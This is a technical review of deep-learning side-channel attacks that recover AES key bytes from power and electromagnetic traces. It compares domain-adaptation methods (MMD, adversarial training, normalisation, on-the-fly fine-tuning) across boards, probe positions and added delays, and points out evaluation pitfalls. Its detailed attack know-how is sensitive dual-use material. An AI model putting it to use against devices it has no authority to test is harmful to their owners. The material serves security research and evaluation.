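A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. During fine-tuning, the loss is

L = L_C + λ Σₗ MMD²(Xₛˡ, Xₜˡ)

L_C is the classification loss, which is high when the network gives a low probability to the correct labels of the profiling traces. Xₛˡ and Xₜˡ are the features that layer l computes from profiling and target traces. The sum runs over the network's final layers, which are fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. λ sets the weight of matching the devices relative to classification.

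At each step, the same network processes one batch of traces from each device. Only the profiling batch has labels, so L_C is computed from that batch alone, while the MMD is computed from both. Training then changes the weights to lower the combined loss. Fine-tuning on L_C alone would just continue the original training. The MMD alone wouldn't be enough either, because the network could reduce it to zero by giving every trace the same features, which would reveal nothing about the key.

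The formula comes from image recognition, where Tzeng and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, added an MMD term for a single layer to the classification loss. They tested it on 31 kinds of office object, training on labelled product photographs from Amazon and adapting to unlabelled webcam pictures. Their network identified 59.4% of the webcam pictures, compared with 52.2% for the best earlier method. Long and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, extended the term to several layers and several kernels, and Cao and colleagues adopted both changes.

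Matching the feature distributions does not guarantee that the labels match. Target traces with a Hamming weight of 3 could end up with the features of profiling traces with a weight of 4, and the MMD could still be small. AES makes this less likely. With random plaintexts, all 256 S-box outputs are equally common whatever the key, so each Hamming weight is as frequent on the target as on the profiling device. A shifted match would put too many traces in some parts of the feature space and too few in others, which would raise the MMD. Cao and colleagues stress that their method places no restriction on the target's key, plaintexts or masks, because the MMD ignores labels. The MMD can be computed without such restrictions, but if the plaintexts on one device were far from random, the label frequencies could differ, and matching the distributions could cause the network to mislabel target traces.

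### Why the later layers are aligned

Earlier research found that the early layers of a network tend to learn general patterns that are useful for many datasets, while later layers specialise in their training data and task. Long and colleagues built on this finding. They also cite evidence that deeper features can make two domains easier to tell apart, because the samples from each form tighter groups. In their image network, they left the first three convolutional layers unchanged, fine-tuned the next two on the classification loss, and applied the MMD to the final three fully connected layers.

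Cao and colleagues also apply the MMD only to the later layers, but they let all the convolutional layers change. They expected these layers to learn to tolerate shifts in time if the target's traces were poorly aligned. The MMD can still affect the earlier layers because the later features depend on them.

One test of which layers to align used a network with three fully connected layers and moved a profile from one board to another. Aligning any one of the three helped. Features from deeper layers were harder to make device-invariant, which fits the idea that later layers are more specialised. Aligning all three usually worked better than aligning one.

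### How strongly to match the devices

If λ is too small, the MMD has almost no influence and the network remains specialised to the profiling device. If λ is too large, the network reduces the MMD by pushing all features close together, which removes the differences between labels. Tzeng and colleagues described both failures and chose λ = 0.25 for their images.

Cao and colleagues tested values of λ from 0.0001 to 100 by moving a profile between two boards, averaging over 20 fine-tuned networks for each value. Every value from 0.001 to 10 greatly improved the attack, but both extremes could fail to improve it. In their main experiments they used 0.1 or 0.05. This wide range matters because the attacker cannot tune λ by checking predictions on the target. However, a low classification loss with a high MMD suggests that λ is too small, and the reverse suggests that it is too large.

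The MMD partly addresses the validation problem that Bhasin and colleagues identified, where accuracy on the profiling board gave no sign that a model was failing elsewhere, because it uses measurements from the target. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, the MMD fell during fine-tuning along with the classification loss on the target, which they could calculate because they knew the key. The target loss levelled off first, after about 30 steps, so reducing the MMD further brought little benefit. Tzeng and colleagues also found that a lower MMD tended to go with higher accuracy on the target, though the layer width with the lowest MMD was not quite the most accurate. A low MMD is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence of a good match.

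### Eight boards with eight keys

The main test used eight boards with the same 8-bit XMEGA microcontroller, each running AES software without countermeasures and with its own fixed key. Cao and colleagues measured power through a 10-ohm resistor and used the Hamming weight of the first S-box output as the label. They trained each profile on 20,000 traces and validated it on 5,000, all from one board, then fine-tuned it with 100 unlabelled traces from the target. They tested all 56 ordered pairs of different boards and averaged the number of traces needed over 100 attacks per pair.

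On its own board, each profile needed between 12 and 17 traces. On other boards, 39 of the 56 pairs needed more than 500, the maximum Cao and colleagues counted in this test. After fine-tuning, 54 pairs needed between 11 and 39 traces and the other two needed 80 and 85, not counting the traces used for adaptation. Fine-tuning made only two pairs worse, each by a single trace.

Before adaptation, transfer between boards was irregular. Profiles transferred almost perfectly between boards 2 and 3, needing 12 and 16 traces, but failed between either of them and the other six. No profile transferred successfully to or from board 7. A profile from board 4 needed 37 traces on board 5, while one from board 5 needed more than 500 on board 4. Differences between the boards must account for much of the loss, because the profile from board 2 worked on board 3 despite a new key but failed on all the others.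 Every board had a different key, so key changes could in theory have caused some of the failures.

Cao and colleagues conclude that misalignment may not be the main problem for convolutional networks, which tolerate some shift. Board 4 had an inaccurate clock, so ten clock cycles filled 616 samples instead of 625, and its leakage was clearly shifted in time. Yet an attack using a profile from board 1 got slightly further on board 4 than on boards 2 and 3, where the key's rank after 500 traces was almost random.

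Simpler remedies did not solve the problem. Training on 20,000 profiling traces instead of 5,000 did not improve transfer, and neither did using smaller networks. Normalising each trace by its own mean and standard deviation helped in some cases, but large differences between boards remained. Fine-tuning improved the attack with and without normalisation.

The published figures for traces needed leave out the traces used for fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker also needs these when first attacking a target, but argue that the method is still better with them included. This is clearly right for the 39 pairs that needed more than 500 traces without adaptation. Even if the attacker records separate traces for adaptation and scoring, the worst pair needs 185 in total. But 13 of the 56 pairs needed fewer than 100 traces without adaptation, so fine-tuning would use more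 target traces than it saved. Ninan, Nimmo and colleagues, in *A Second Look at the Portability of Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks*, treat the omission as a pitfall that leads to over-optimistic results. The attacker needs to fine-tune only once per target, since the adjusted network still works if the owner changes the key.

Fine-tuning ran for 15 passes through the data and took less than two minutes on one graphics card in every experiment. Cao and colleagues varied the number of adaptation traces from 100 to 900 and found that 100 were enough. More traces made little difference on the XMEGA boards, but they gave steadier results on noisier data, where the MMD is harder to estimate.

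### Electromagnetic traces and hardware AES

The researchers repeated the test on the same eight chips with an electromagnetic probe, placed by hand over roughly the same spot each time. The best signal-to-noise ratio was about a tenth of that for power. Before adaptation, 29 of the 56 pairs needed more than 500 traces. After fine-tuning with 100 target traces, all pairs needed between 26 and 77, again not counting those 100. A profile used on its own chip needed between 26 and 42.

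Board 7's power profile had failed on every other board, but in this test its electromagnetic profile recovered the key byte on five of the seven within 500 traces. Whether two devices are a good match therefore depends on how the attacker measures them as well as on the chips. Similar power traces from two boards do not guarantee that a profile made with an electromagnetic probe will transfer between them.

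AES is harder to attack in dedicated hardware, because the chip processes many bytes at once and the activity from the other bytes adds noise. Cao and colleagues used three SAKURA-G boards, each with an FPGA (a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture) that performed a whole round of AES in each clock cycle. The label was the number of bits that flip when a byte of the final ciphertext replaces an earlier value in a register. The signal-to-noise ratio reached only about 0.025, a hundredth of the ratio on the XMEGA boards.

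An attack using a profile trained on 85,000 traces needed around 1,000 target traces on the profiling board and often about twice as many on another. Fine-tuning with 200 unlabelled target traces improved every cross-device attack, and most came close to the result on the profiling board. There was much less room for improvement than on the XMEGA boards, because the profiles had lost less when moved to another board. There was also much less room for improvement on masked AES traces from the 2018 CHES contest, recorded on 32-bit microcontrollers, but fine-tuning again helped.

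### Added noise and clock jitter

A target may also differ from the profiling device because its owner has switched on a countermeasure. Cao and colleagues simulated this with ASCAD, a public set of electromagnetic traces from an 8-bit microcontroller running masked AES. They trained on the original traces, fine-tuned with 200 unlabeled altered traces, and then attacked altered traces. Both sets came from the same chip, so these experiments test the method on a different kind of domain shift from a change of device.

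The profile needed 345 of the original traces. With strong random noise added to every sample, it needed more than 5,000. Fine-tuning reduced this number substantially.

Clock jitter was much harder. Cao and colleagues imitated an unstable clock by adding and removing samples at random points in each trace. The original profile made no progress on these traces. After fine-tuning, guessing entropy fell as the attack used more traces, but 5,000 traces were still not enough to recover the key byte. One likely reason is that jitter moves the leakage to a different place in each trace, and the network had no labelled traces with jitter from which to learn to find it. A difference between two boards, by contrast, stays roughly the same from trace to trace, so one adjustment to the network can correct for much of it.

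In *RFA-SCA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods handle jitter poorly because they rely on a single constraint. They keep the MMD and add two terms to the loss. One matches the covariances of the features on the two devices. The other rewards the network for making confident predictions on target traces, which discourages it from placing the boundary between two labels where many traces lie. They report recovering the key in every trial across six scenarios drawn from ASCAD, the CHES contest, SAKURA-G and XMEGA. In three of these, including ASCAD traces with timing disturbances, their method needed 14% to 33% fewer traces than the best alternative.

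All these methods need traces from the target before the attack can begin, which Sayadi and colleagues give as a reason to generate synthetic devices instead. But the MMD can also be used without target traces. *PD-Net* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to match features across several profiling devices, so that the network needs no adjustment for a new device. Other researchers replace the MMD with a domain discriminator, a second network that learns to identify which device a feature came from.

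## How does adversarial learning produce features that do not depend on the device?

Adversarial learning trains a network against a domain discriminator, which is itself trained to identify the device from the network's features. This pushes the network towards features that let the discriminator do no better than chance. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *AL-PA*, used this approach to move AES profiles between microcontroller boards and reported better results than earlier methods. Wang, Ninan and colleagues (2023), in *Portability of Deep-Learning Side-Channel Attacks against Software Discrepancies*, found that the approach mostly failed when the two devices ran different software.

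### Three networks with one objective

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues developed the method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) for tasks such as classifying images and product reviews. In a side-channel attack, the first network, the feature extractor, turns a trace into a list of features. From these features, a label classifier estimates the probability of each label, and a domain discriminator estimates the probability that the trace came from the target.

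The loss combines the errors of the last two networks:

L = L_C(θ_E, θ_C) − λ L_D(θ_E, θ_D)

Here θ_E, θ_C and θ_D are the weights of the extractor, classifier and discriminator. L_C is the classification loss on the profiling traces, as in the MMD method. L_D is high when the discriminator gives a low probability to the correct device. The attacker always knows which device a trace came from, so L_D can include target traces even though their labels are unknown.

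Training looks for the weights that solve

min over θ_E, θ_C  max over θ_D  of  L_C − λ L_D

Because of the minus sign, maximising L over the discriminator's weights lowers L_D, so the discriminator gets better at identifying devices. Minimising L over the extractor's weights lowers L_C but raises L_D, so the features become better for predicting the label and worse for identifying the device.

A discriminator that outputs 50% for every trace has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per trace. The extractor cannot keep the loss above this level for long, because a discriminator that is usually wrong would improve by reversing its predictions. If training succeeds, the discriminator therefore ends up performing no better than chance.

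The MMD also measures how well a function can separate the features of the two devices, but its kernel allows this to be computed with a formula, while adversarial training has to train a discriminator to find the function. The discriminator can learn differences that a badly chosen kernel would barely detect, but it may miss others if it is too small or poorly trained.

### Gradient reversal

A network learns by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to calculate how it would change with each weight. These rates of change are the gradient. Training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the extractor were trained this way on L_D, it would learn to make the two devices easier to tell apart.

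The solution is a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) had already described. It passes features forward unchanged, but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. One training step goes as follows:

1. The extractor computes features for a batch of labelled profiling traces and a batch of unlabelled target traces.
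2. The classifier predicts labels for the profiling traces, which gives L_C.
3. The discriminator predicts the device for every trace, which gives L_D.
4. The gradient of L_C flows back through the classifier to the extractor. The gradient of L_D flows back through the discriminator and reaches the extractor with its sign reversed.
5. All three networks update their weights, with a step size μ:

θ_E ← θ_E − μ (∂L_C/∂θ_E − λ ∂L_D/∂θ_E)

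θ_C ← θ_C − μ ∂L_C/∂θ_C

θ_D ← θ_D − μ λ ∂L_D/∂θ_D

After many such steps, the attacker discards the discriminator. The extractor and classifier together form the model F, which scores key guesses in the usual way.

Suppose the only feature, h, is 0 on a profiling trace and 2 on a target trace. The discriminator currently gives the target device a probability of 1/(1 + e^(1−h)), so it assigns a probability of 73% to the correct device on both traces. If training could move the features directly, with μ and λ both equal to 1, an ordinary step on L_D would move them further apart, to −0.27 and 2.27. The reversed gradient would move them closer together, to 0.27 and 1.73.

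In this example, the size of each move is one minus the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct device. If that probability were 99.9%, the features would move by only 0.001. Adversarial training can therefore stall when two devices differ so much that the discriminator is almost never wrong. Ganin and colleagues note that this problem can arise early in training, and that a remedy from generative adversarial networks, which use similar adversarial training to create synthetic data, also applies here.

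They illustrated the method with points in a plane that form two interlocking half-moons, one for each label. The labelled set had 150 points per half-moon. The unlabelled target set was a fresh sample of the same shapes, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden neurons classified the labelled points accurately but made errors on the rotated ones. With adversarial training, the same network classified both sets perfectly, and its features for the target points were spread evenly among those for the labelled points.

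### What a discriminator at chance proves

The discriminator's error rate, ε, gives an estimate of how far apart the two devices are:

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

The estimate is 2 when the discriminator is always right and 0 when it is wrong half the time. Ganin and colleagues measure the error rate ε on examples held out from the discriminator's training, because a network can memorise which device its training examples came from.

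An estimate of 0 proves only that this discriminator found no usable difference. If a feature has the values 0 and 3 on the profiling device and 1 and 2 on the target, a discriminator whose probability can only rise or only fall as the feature increases will give 50% for every value. A slightly larger network could separate the devices perfectly by checking whether the value is near the middle. The label classifier may be sensitive to such a difference even if the discriminator is not, so Ganin and colleagues require a discriminator that can represent every function the classifier can.

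As with the MMD, giving every trace the same features would prevent the discriminator from telling the devices apart, so its error rate means little unless the classification loss is also low. Even then, traces with the same label may have different features on the two devices.

The theory behind the method makes this gap explicit. Ganin and colleagues start from a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. Leaving out terms that shrink as the number of samples grows, it is

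target error ≤ profiling error + divergence + best joint error

The profiling error is the share of profiling traces that the classifier gets wrong. The divergence is the distance that the discriminator estimates. In the simplest case, with two labels, its definition is

divergence = 2 × max over η of | Pr_profiling[η = 1] − Pr_target[η = 1] |

where η is any allowed classifier that outputs 0 or 1. The best joint error is the lowest total that any single classifier can achieve when its error rates on the two devices are added together.

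The attacker can measure the profiling error and estimate the divergence, and adversarial training lowers both. The best joint error depends on the features that the extractor produces, so training can also increase it. The attacker can't detect this increase without labels from the target.

### Perfect alignment with the labels swapped

Suppose there are two equally common labels, low and high, which produce measurements of 1 and 2 on the profiling device. On the target, the probe is upside down, so the same labels produce −1 and −2. An extractor could align the devices in two ways:

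| | Profiling, low | Profiling, high | Target, low | Target, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Feature if the extractor drops the minus sign | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Feature if the extractor adds 3 to negative values | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With either extractor, the feature is 1 for half of each device's traces and 2 for the other half, so no discriminator can tell the devices apart better than chance. A classifier that labels 2 as "high" makes no errors on the profiling device. On the target, however, it is always right with the first extractor and always wrong with the second.

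The bound allows for this case. With the second extractor, any rule that classifies one device correctly misclassifies the other, and a rule that ignores the feature is wrong half the time on both. The best joint error is therefore 1, so the bound guarantees only that the target error is at most 100%. The loss L is the same for both extractors, so which one training produces depends on where it starts and which functions the network learns most easily. The MMD would also be zero for both.

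Collecting more target traces would not fix an AES attack with swapped labels, because the errors are consistent and each extra trace adds evidence against the correct key.

This kind of mismatch could also arise with the probe the right way up, if the attacker profiles with one fixed key and the extractor relies on plaintext leakage. When the plaintexts are random, the discriminator can barely use this leakage to tell the devices apart, but the leakage leads to wrong labels on a target with a different key. Profiling with many keys removes this shortcut. The extractor evidently did not rely mainly on it in the MMD tests on eight boards, where adaptation worked even though each board had its own fixed key.

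One remedy is to match features label by label. *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2026) studies attacks that infer what someone is typing from the sound. It combines adversarial training with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together features that share a label and pushes apart those that do not. Drawing the matching pairs from different keyboards gives the same keystroke similar features on all of them. Adversarial training removes information about the keyboard, but does not by itself match features for each keystroke. However, the attacker needs labelled recordings from at least two devices.

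### Why random plaintexts help

Matching the overall distribution of features makes sense only if the labels are equally frequent on both devices. Suppose two labels, "low" and "high", are equally common on the profiling device, but 90% of the target's traces are low. Even ideal features, which identify the label perfectly on both devices, would then help identify the device. A discriminator that classified low traces as "target" and high traces as "profiling device" would be right 70% of the time, and training would penalise the features. If training did force the distributions to match, the classifier would label half of the target traces high, although only 10% are, so it would mislabel at least 40% of the target traces.

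This problem does not arise for AES when the plaintexts are random. The S-box and the XOR with a key byte each only rearrange the 256 byte values, so the attacker knows the target's label frequencies without knowing its key or any of its labels.

Like the MMD, a good discriminator could detect a wrong match between Hamming weights that are not equally common, such as 3 and 4. But the weights from 0 to 8 occur for 1, 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8 and 1 of the 256 S-box outputs, so it would miss a swap of weights 3 and 5 or a reversal of the whole scale. If the labels are the 256 outputs themselves, they are all equally common, and frequencies cannot rule out any wrong match. The method then relies on the two devices leaking in similar ways, so that the correct match is the easiest to learn.

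The attacker usually cannot choose the target's plaintexts. If every message began with the same header byte, all the target's traces would have the same label for that byte. But the attack on that byte would then fail with or without adaptation, because it needs different plaintexts to separate the key guesses.

### A target with only one label

If the secret is a neural network's architecture, the attacker can run ten candidate architectures equally often on the profiling device, but the victim's traces normally all have the same label because the victim runs only one network.

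Ideal features would place all the target's traces with the profiling traces of the correct candidate. A discriminator could then be right 95% of the time by labelling traces of that candidate "target" and traces of the other nine "profiling device". Adversarial training penalizes features that let the discriminator succeed, so it would spread the target's traces over all ten candidates. If it succeeded completely, and the classifier was still perfect on the profiling device, the classifier would mislabel 90% of the target traces. Combining repeated runs would hardly help, since each candidate would receive about a tenth of them. A small λ would limit the damage only by weakening the alignment. The MMD has the same weakness, because it also compares the overall distributions.

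The attacker can avoid the problem by aligning several profiling devices with each other and leaving the target out, which is a form of domain generalisation. The attacker can run every candidate equally often on each profiling device, so the label frequencies match. The discriminator then learns to identify which profiling device a trace came from.

There is little evidence so far that the discriminator helps much in this setting. Sayadi and colleagues included a discriminator with gradient reversal in their system for generating synthetic boards, but removing it changed the result on the Piñata board by less than the variation between training runs.

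*PINsight* (2026) reports a more direct test, using an attack that infers PINs from Wi-Fi signals. It compares adversarial training, the MMD and contrastive learning with an otherwise identical model that has no term for matching domains. Adversarial and contrastive training did about as well as the plain model, and the MMD did worse. All the models performed well in a new room but much less well in a new position. The paper's explanation is that varied training data already leads a model to rely on features that transfer. If so, the main benefit of profiling several devices comes from the extra data, though Wi-Fi signals may not behave like power traces.

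### Adversarial attacks on AES

*AL-PA* was an early use of adversarial learning to recover AES keys, and it trains a network to learn device-invariant features. The attack needs only one profiling device and no preprocessing designed for a particular target, but Sayadi and colleagues class it among the methods that need unlabelled target traces. *AL-PA* reports better results than the state-of-the-art methods of the time in tests on eight XMEGA microcontrollers, the same number and type as in the main MMD experiment, which was also led by its first author, Pei Cao. However, eight copies of one 8-bit chip differ much less than many pairs of devices that an attacker might face.

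Wang and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the attacker knows the AES source code but not how the owner has modified or compiled it. They used two XMEGA boards and two boards with a 32-bit STM32 microcontroller. In each pair, one board was used for profiling and the other, which had a different key, was the target. When both boards ran the same software, a convolutional network trained on the profiling device with Hamming weights as labels needed only five traces to attack the XMEGA target and six to attack the STM32.

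They then simulated a countermeasure by shifting each target trace by a random delay. For adversarial adaptation, they used 40,000 labelled profiling traces and 40,000 unlabelled target traces. These are the numbers of traces needed to recover a key byte, not counting the 40,000 for adaptation:

| Target | Longest delay | Without adaptation | With adversarial adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMEGA | 50 samples | 170 | 486 |
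| XMEGA | 100 samples | 786 | 1,531 |
| XMEGA | 200 samples | 4,115 | 3,831 |
| STM32 | 50 samples | 127 | Key not recovered |
| STM32 | 100 samples | 754 | Key not recovered |
| STM32 | 200 samples | 4,201 | Key not recovered |

Adaptation helped in only one case out of six, and only slightly. If the 40,000 adaptation traces count, it helped in none. On the STM32, it made a working profile fail. The experiment does not show why. The network may have matched delayed traces to the wrong labels, or discarded information about the label along with information about the delay.

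Changing the compiler's optimisation level moves the leakage to a different part of the trace. Wang and colleagues profiled code compiled for small size, then attacked code compiled at three other levels. The plain network failed on all three. After they shifted the window of samples the network examined, it recovered the key byte at two levels, with 204 and 1,683 traces. Adversarial adaptation failed at all three levels, with or without the shifted windows. The results were similar for three kinds of code obfuscation, which rewrites a program to make it hard to understand. Shifting the window was enough to recover the key byte in two cases, and adversarial adaptation failed in all three.

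Training on labelled traces from every software version worked far better. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 profiling traces but divided them among four optimisation levels, and the network needed 7 to 19 target traces at each level. The same approach needed 5 to 29 traces for the original and obfuscated code. Training with random delays reduced the number of target traces to between 6 and 8 on the STM32, whatever the target's delay. The network could therefore find the leakage when it had suitable labelled examples. However, the attacker must anticipate every version that the target might run.

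Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their adversarial network was not optimal, so a better design might work better. Ninan and colleagues later used the same code on electromagnetic traces from devices running identical software, and it recovered some keys that the plain network could not.

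## Do adaptation methods hold up on harder targets, with every trace counted?

Adaptation can help on harder targets, but no method tested so far helps reliably. Some published gains shrink or vanish once the count includes the target traces used for adaptation. In 2024, Ninan and colleagues compared four adaptation methods on electromagnetic traces from an 8-bit and a 32-bit chip, with the probe in nine positions. Only correlation power analysis, which uses no profile, recovered the key byte at every position on both chips, and it failed everywhere once they added random delays.

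### Two pairs of chips and nine probe positions

Most of the good results for the MMD and adversarial methods came from 8-bit XMEGA microcontrollers, which leak strongly. Ninan and colleagues used two XMEGA chips and two 32-bit STM32F3 chips. A 32-bit chip handles more data at once and finishes the same function in fewer cycles, which generally leaves less leakage to measure. All four chips ran the same AES software without countermeasures, and the two chips of each type had different keys.

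Ninan and colleagues divided each chip's surface, about 7 millimetres square, into a three-by-three grid and placed the probe by hand, in a holder about 5 millimetres above the chip. They measured each profiling chip only at the centre, but each target at all nine positions. Their public dataset contains 3 million traces, 150,000 for each combination of chip and position they measured. They trained each network on 135,000 traces from the profiling chip and allowed the profiled attacks up to 10,000 from the target.

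They also made a version of the dataset with each trace shifted by a random 0 to 20 samples. The profiling traces apparently had these shifts too, so a network could learn to handle them. In the delay tests by Wang and colleagues, only the target's traces had delays.

Neighbouring probe positions are about 2.3 millimetres apart. A careful attacker would usually place the probe more accurately than that, so the eight off-centre positions exaggerate ordinary placement error. The centre position comes closest to testing a change of chip and key alone.

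### Normalisation across devices

The simplest of the four adaptation methods is normalisation, which Montminy and colleagues had used for template attacks in 2013. For each point in time j, the attacker computes the mean μ and variance v over the profiling traces (subscript p) and over the target traces (subscript t). The attacker then rescales every target trace x:

x_new[j] = √vₚ[j] · (x[j] − μₜ[j]) / √vₜ[j] + μₚ[j]

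Suppose that at one sample point the profiling traces have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the target traces have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 4. A target value of 34 is one standard deviation above the target's mean, so it becomes 12, which is one standard deviation above the profiling mean. The attacker needs no labels and does not have to retrain the network.

This normalisation corrects any difference in offset or scale, separately at each point. It works best on aligned traces, because otherwise the mean at one point mixes several operations. For this reason, Cao, Zhang and colleagues preferred to normalise each trace by its own overall mean and standard deviation. Normalisation also cannot undo a change of sign. In the earlier example of an upside-down probe, it would turn the target's measurement for "low" (−1) into the profiling device's measurement for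 "high" (2), swapping the labels.

The number of target traces also matters, because with only ten, the estimated mean at each point is typically off by about a third of a standard deviation.

### Fine-tuning once for every key guess

Ninan and colleagues compared normalisation with the MMD method, adversarial adaptation and their new method, on-the-fly fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning retrains the network on labelled target traces, but the attacker needs the key to compute those labels. In on-the-fly fine-tuning, the attacker therefore tries all 256 values of the key byte. For each guess, the attacker labels the target traces as if the guess were right, retrains the network's last two layers, and checks how accurately the network reproduces those labels. Labels from a wrong guess are mostly unrelated to the traces, so the correct guess should give the highest accuracy.

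The labels have to be Hamming weights. If they were the 256 S-box outputs, every key guess would sort the traces into the same 256 groups with different labels, and the network could learn any of these labelings equally easily.

With 10,000 target traces, retraining 256 times took 28 hours on a desktop computer with a graphics card, while each of the other three methods took half an hour or less.

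The comparison also included PCA, LDA and the Fourier transform, each used to transform traces before they reach the network. The Fourier transform describes a trace by the strength of each frequency in it and discards most of the timing information.

### Correlation power analysis as a baseline

Correlation power analysis needs only the target. For each key guess k, the attacker predicts the Hamming weight hᵢ of the S-box output for every trace i, then calculates how closely the predictions follow the measurements at each point j:

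r[k, j] = Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(xᵢ[j] − x̄[j]) / √( Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)² · Σᵢ (xᵢ[j] − x̄[j])² )

Bars denote averages over the traces. The result lies between −1 and 1, and the attack selects the guess with the strongest correlation at any point. The formula uses nothing from another device, so a new chip or probe position can only make the leakage stronger or weaker, not create a mismatch.

A profile is worth making only if it beats this baseline. On the profiling chips, a convolutional network needed 2 traces for the XMEGA and 21 for the STM32F3, while correlation power analysis needed 90 and 3,000.

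### How often each method worked

The table gives the number of target positions, out of nine, at which each attack recovered the key byte. Every attack except the one in the first row uses a convolutional network.

| Attack | XMEGA | XMEGA with delay | STM32F3 | STM32F3 with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation power analysis | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| No adaptation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fourier transform | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
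| PCA | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| LDA | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Normalisation | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| MMD | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adversarial | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| On-the-fly fine-tuning | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Template attacks worked with 14 and 20 traces on the profiling chips but failed at all nine positions on both targets. Correlation power analysis needed 10,300 traces at one position on the STM32F3, slightly over the trace limit for the other attacks.

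Adversarial adaptation and on-the-fly fine-tuning had the widest reach of the profiled attacks on the XMEGA, but that ranking did not hold on the STM32F3, the harder chip. Adversarial adaptation recovered nothing on the STM32F3 with random delay, where the unadapted network still worked at five positions. Wang and colleagues had seen the same failure on power traces from this type of chip. On-the-fly fine-tuning recovered nothing on the STM32F3 even without delay.

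Equal totals also hide differences between positions. These are the numbers of traces needed on the STM32F3 without delay, including any used for adaptation:

| Probe position | Correlation power analysis | No adaptation | Normalisation | MMD | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,300 | 1,640 | 2,000 | 6,000 | Failed |
| 2 | 2,500 | 113 | 30 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 1,600 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
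| 4 | 3,300 | 697 | 30 | Failed | 1,000 |
| 5 (centre) | 3,100 | 49 | 20 | 250 | 1,500 |
| 6 | 3,700 | 1,198 | 2,000 | Failed | 1,000 |
| 7 | 900 | Failed | Failed | Failed | 10,000 |
| 8 | 7,200 | Failed | Failed | 5,000 | Failed |
| 9 | 2,900 | Failed | Failed | 8,000 | Failed |

Normalisation saved the most traces, but only at positions where the network already worked without adaptation. Adaptation with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) made the attack succeed at two positions where the unadapted network failed, but made it fail at two others where that network had succeeded.

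The traces contained usable leakage even where the profile failed. At position 7, correlation power analysis did better than anywhere else on the chip, yet the unadapted profile failed and the adversarial method used all 10,000 traces. Position 3 showed no obvious peaks in a standard leakage test, but correlation power analysis recovered the key byte there with about half as many traces as at the centre.

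The two chips without delay gave 18 combinations of chip and position. Normalisation needed the fewest traces at six of them, and correlation power analysis at another six. One of the three transforms was best at three, the unadapted network at two and MMD at one. Adversarial adaptation was never best, despite its wide reach on the XMEGA.

Delay defeats correlation power analysis because the leakage no longer falls at a fixed point j. If the leakage lasted a single sample, spreading it over 21 possible points in time would make the correlation about 21 times weaker. The number of traces needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so it would rise about 440-fold. Real leakage usually lasts longer than one sample, which makes the increase smaller. The Fourier transform worked at more positions on the XMEGA with delay than without it, presumably because a shift in time barely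 changes the strength of each frequency.

An attacker can run every method on the same recorded traces and check a full key with one known pair of plaintext and ciphertext, so there is no need to choose a method in advance. Ninan and colleagues recommend that evaluators also try every method, leaving on-the-fly fine-tuning until last because it is slow. When there was delay, every method failed at one XMEGA position and two STM32F3 positions.

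The results at the centre suggest that the probe causes much of the loss. When Ninan and colleagues moved from one chip to the other with the probe in nominally the same place, the unadapted network needed 220 traces instead of 2 on the XMEGA and 49 instead of 21 on the STM32F3. Wang and colleagues, an overlapping team, had measured power on the same two types of chip, and their network needed 5 traces instead of 1 and 6 instead of 5. The two studies used different labels and software settings, so the comparison is rough.

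These results come from one pair of chips of each type and one key byte. The MMD tests also used a smaller network than the other tests, and their labels were Hamming weights instead of S-box outputs. Ninan and colleagues accept that better tuning could improve any of the methods.

### Leaving out the adaptation traces

Ninan and colleagues measure the smallest number of traces with which an attacker can adapt and then recover the key byte, using the same traces for both steps. Many papers count only the traces used for scoring.

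The MMD method was tested on the XMEGA with and without counting the traces used for adaptation. At the centre position, it needed 250 traces when all were counted. When the network was adapted with up to 10,000 traces and these were left out, the count was 45. The unadapted network needed 220 traces at that position, so with the incomplete count, adaptation appears to reduce the number of traces almost fivefold, while with the full count it increases the number slightly. At each of the four other positions where the method worked, the full count was 250 traces, and the incomplete counts were 24, 34, 45 and 150.

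The full counts may be a little too high. All five are exactly 250, which suggests that 250 was the smallest number tried. Cao and colleagues found that 100 adaptation traces were enough on XMEGA boards, so the true minimum could be nearer 100. Even 100 traces would improve on the unadapted network only at the centre, because that network needed between 6 and 27 traces at the other four positions.

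Leaving out the adaptation traces also inflates the improvement that Cao and colleagues report. Fine-tuning does rescue profiles that would otherwise fail, but they describe the gain as more than twentyfold because attacks went from over 500 traces, where they stopped counting, to around 20. Including the 100 adaptation traces raises the second figure to around 120, which supports only a gain of more than fourfold. The omission matters much less for their tests on hardware AES, where attacks took around 1,000 traces.

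The omission was far larger in the tests by Wang and colleagues, which used 40,000 unlabelled target traces but reported a figure of 486. In the newer study, adversarial adaptation often recovered the key byte with far fewer traces, 500 to 2,000 in total.

Preprocessing can introduce the same error. An evaluator who recomputes PCA on the target's traces must count those traces. Ninan and colleagues avoided this by reusing the PCA transformation from the profiling chip.

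### Adapting with labels the attacker cannot have

The second error is to fine-tune on labelled target traces. The labels depend on the key, so anyone who can compute them doesn't need the attack. If the label is the S-box output, the key byte can be recovered from a single labelled trace by inverting the S-box and XORing the result with the plaintext byte.

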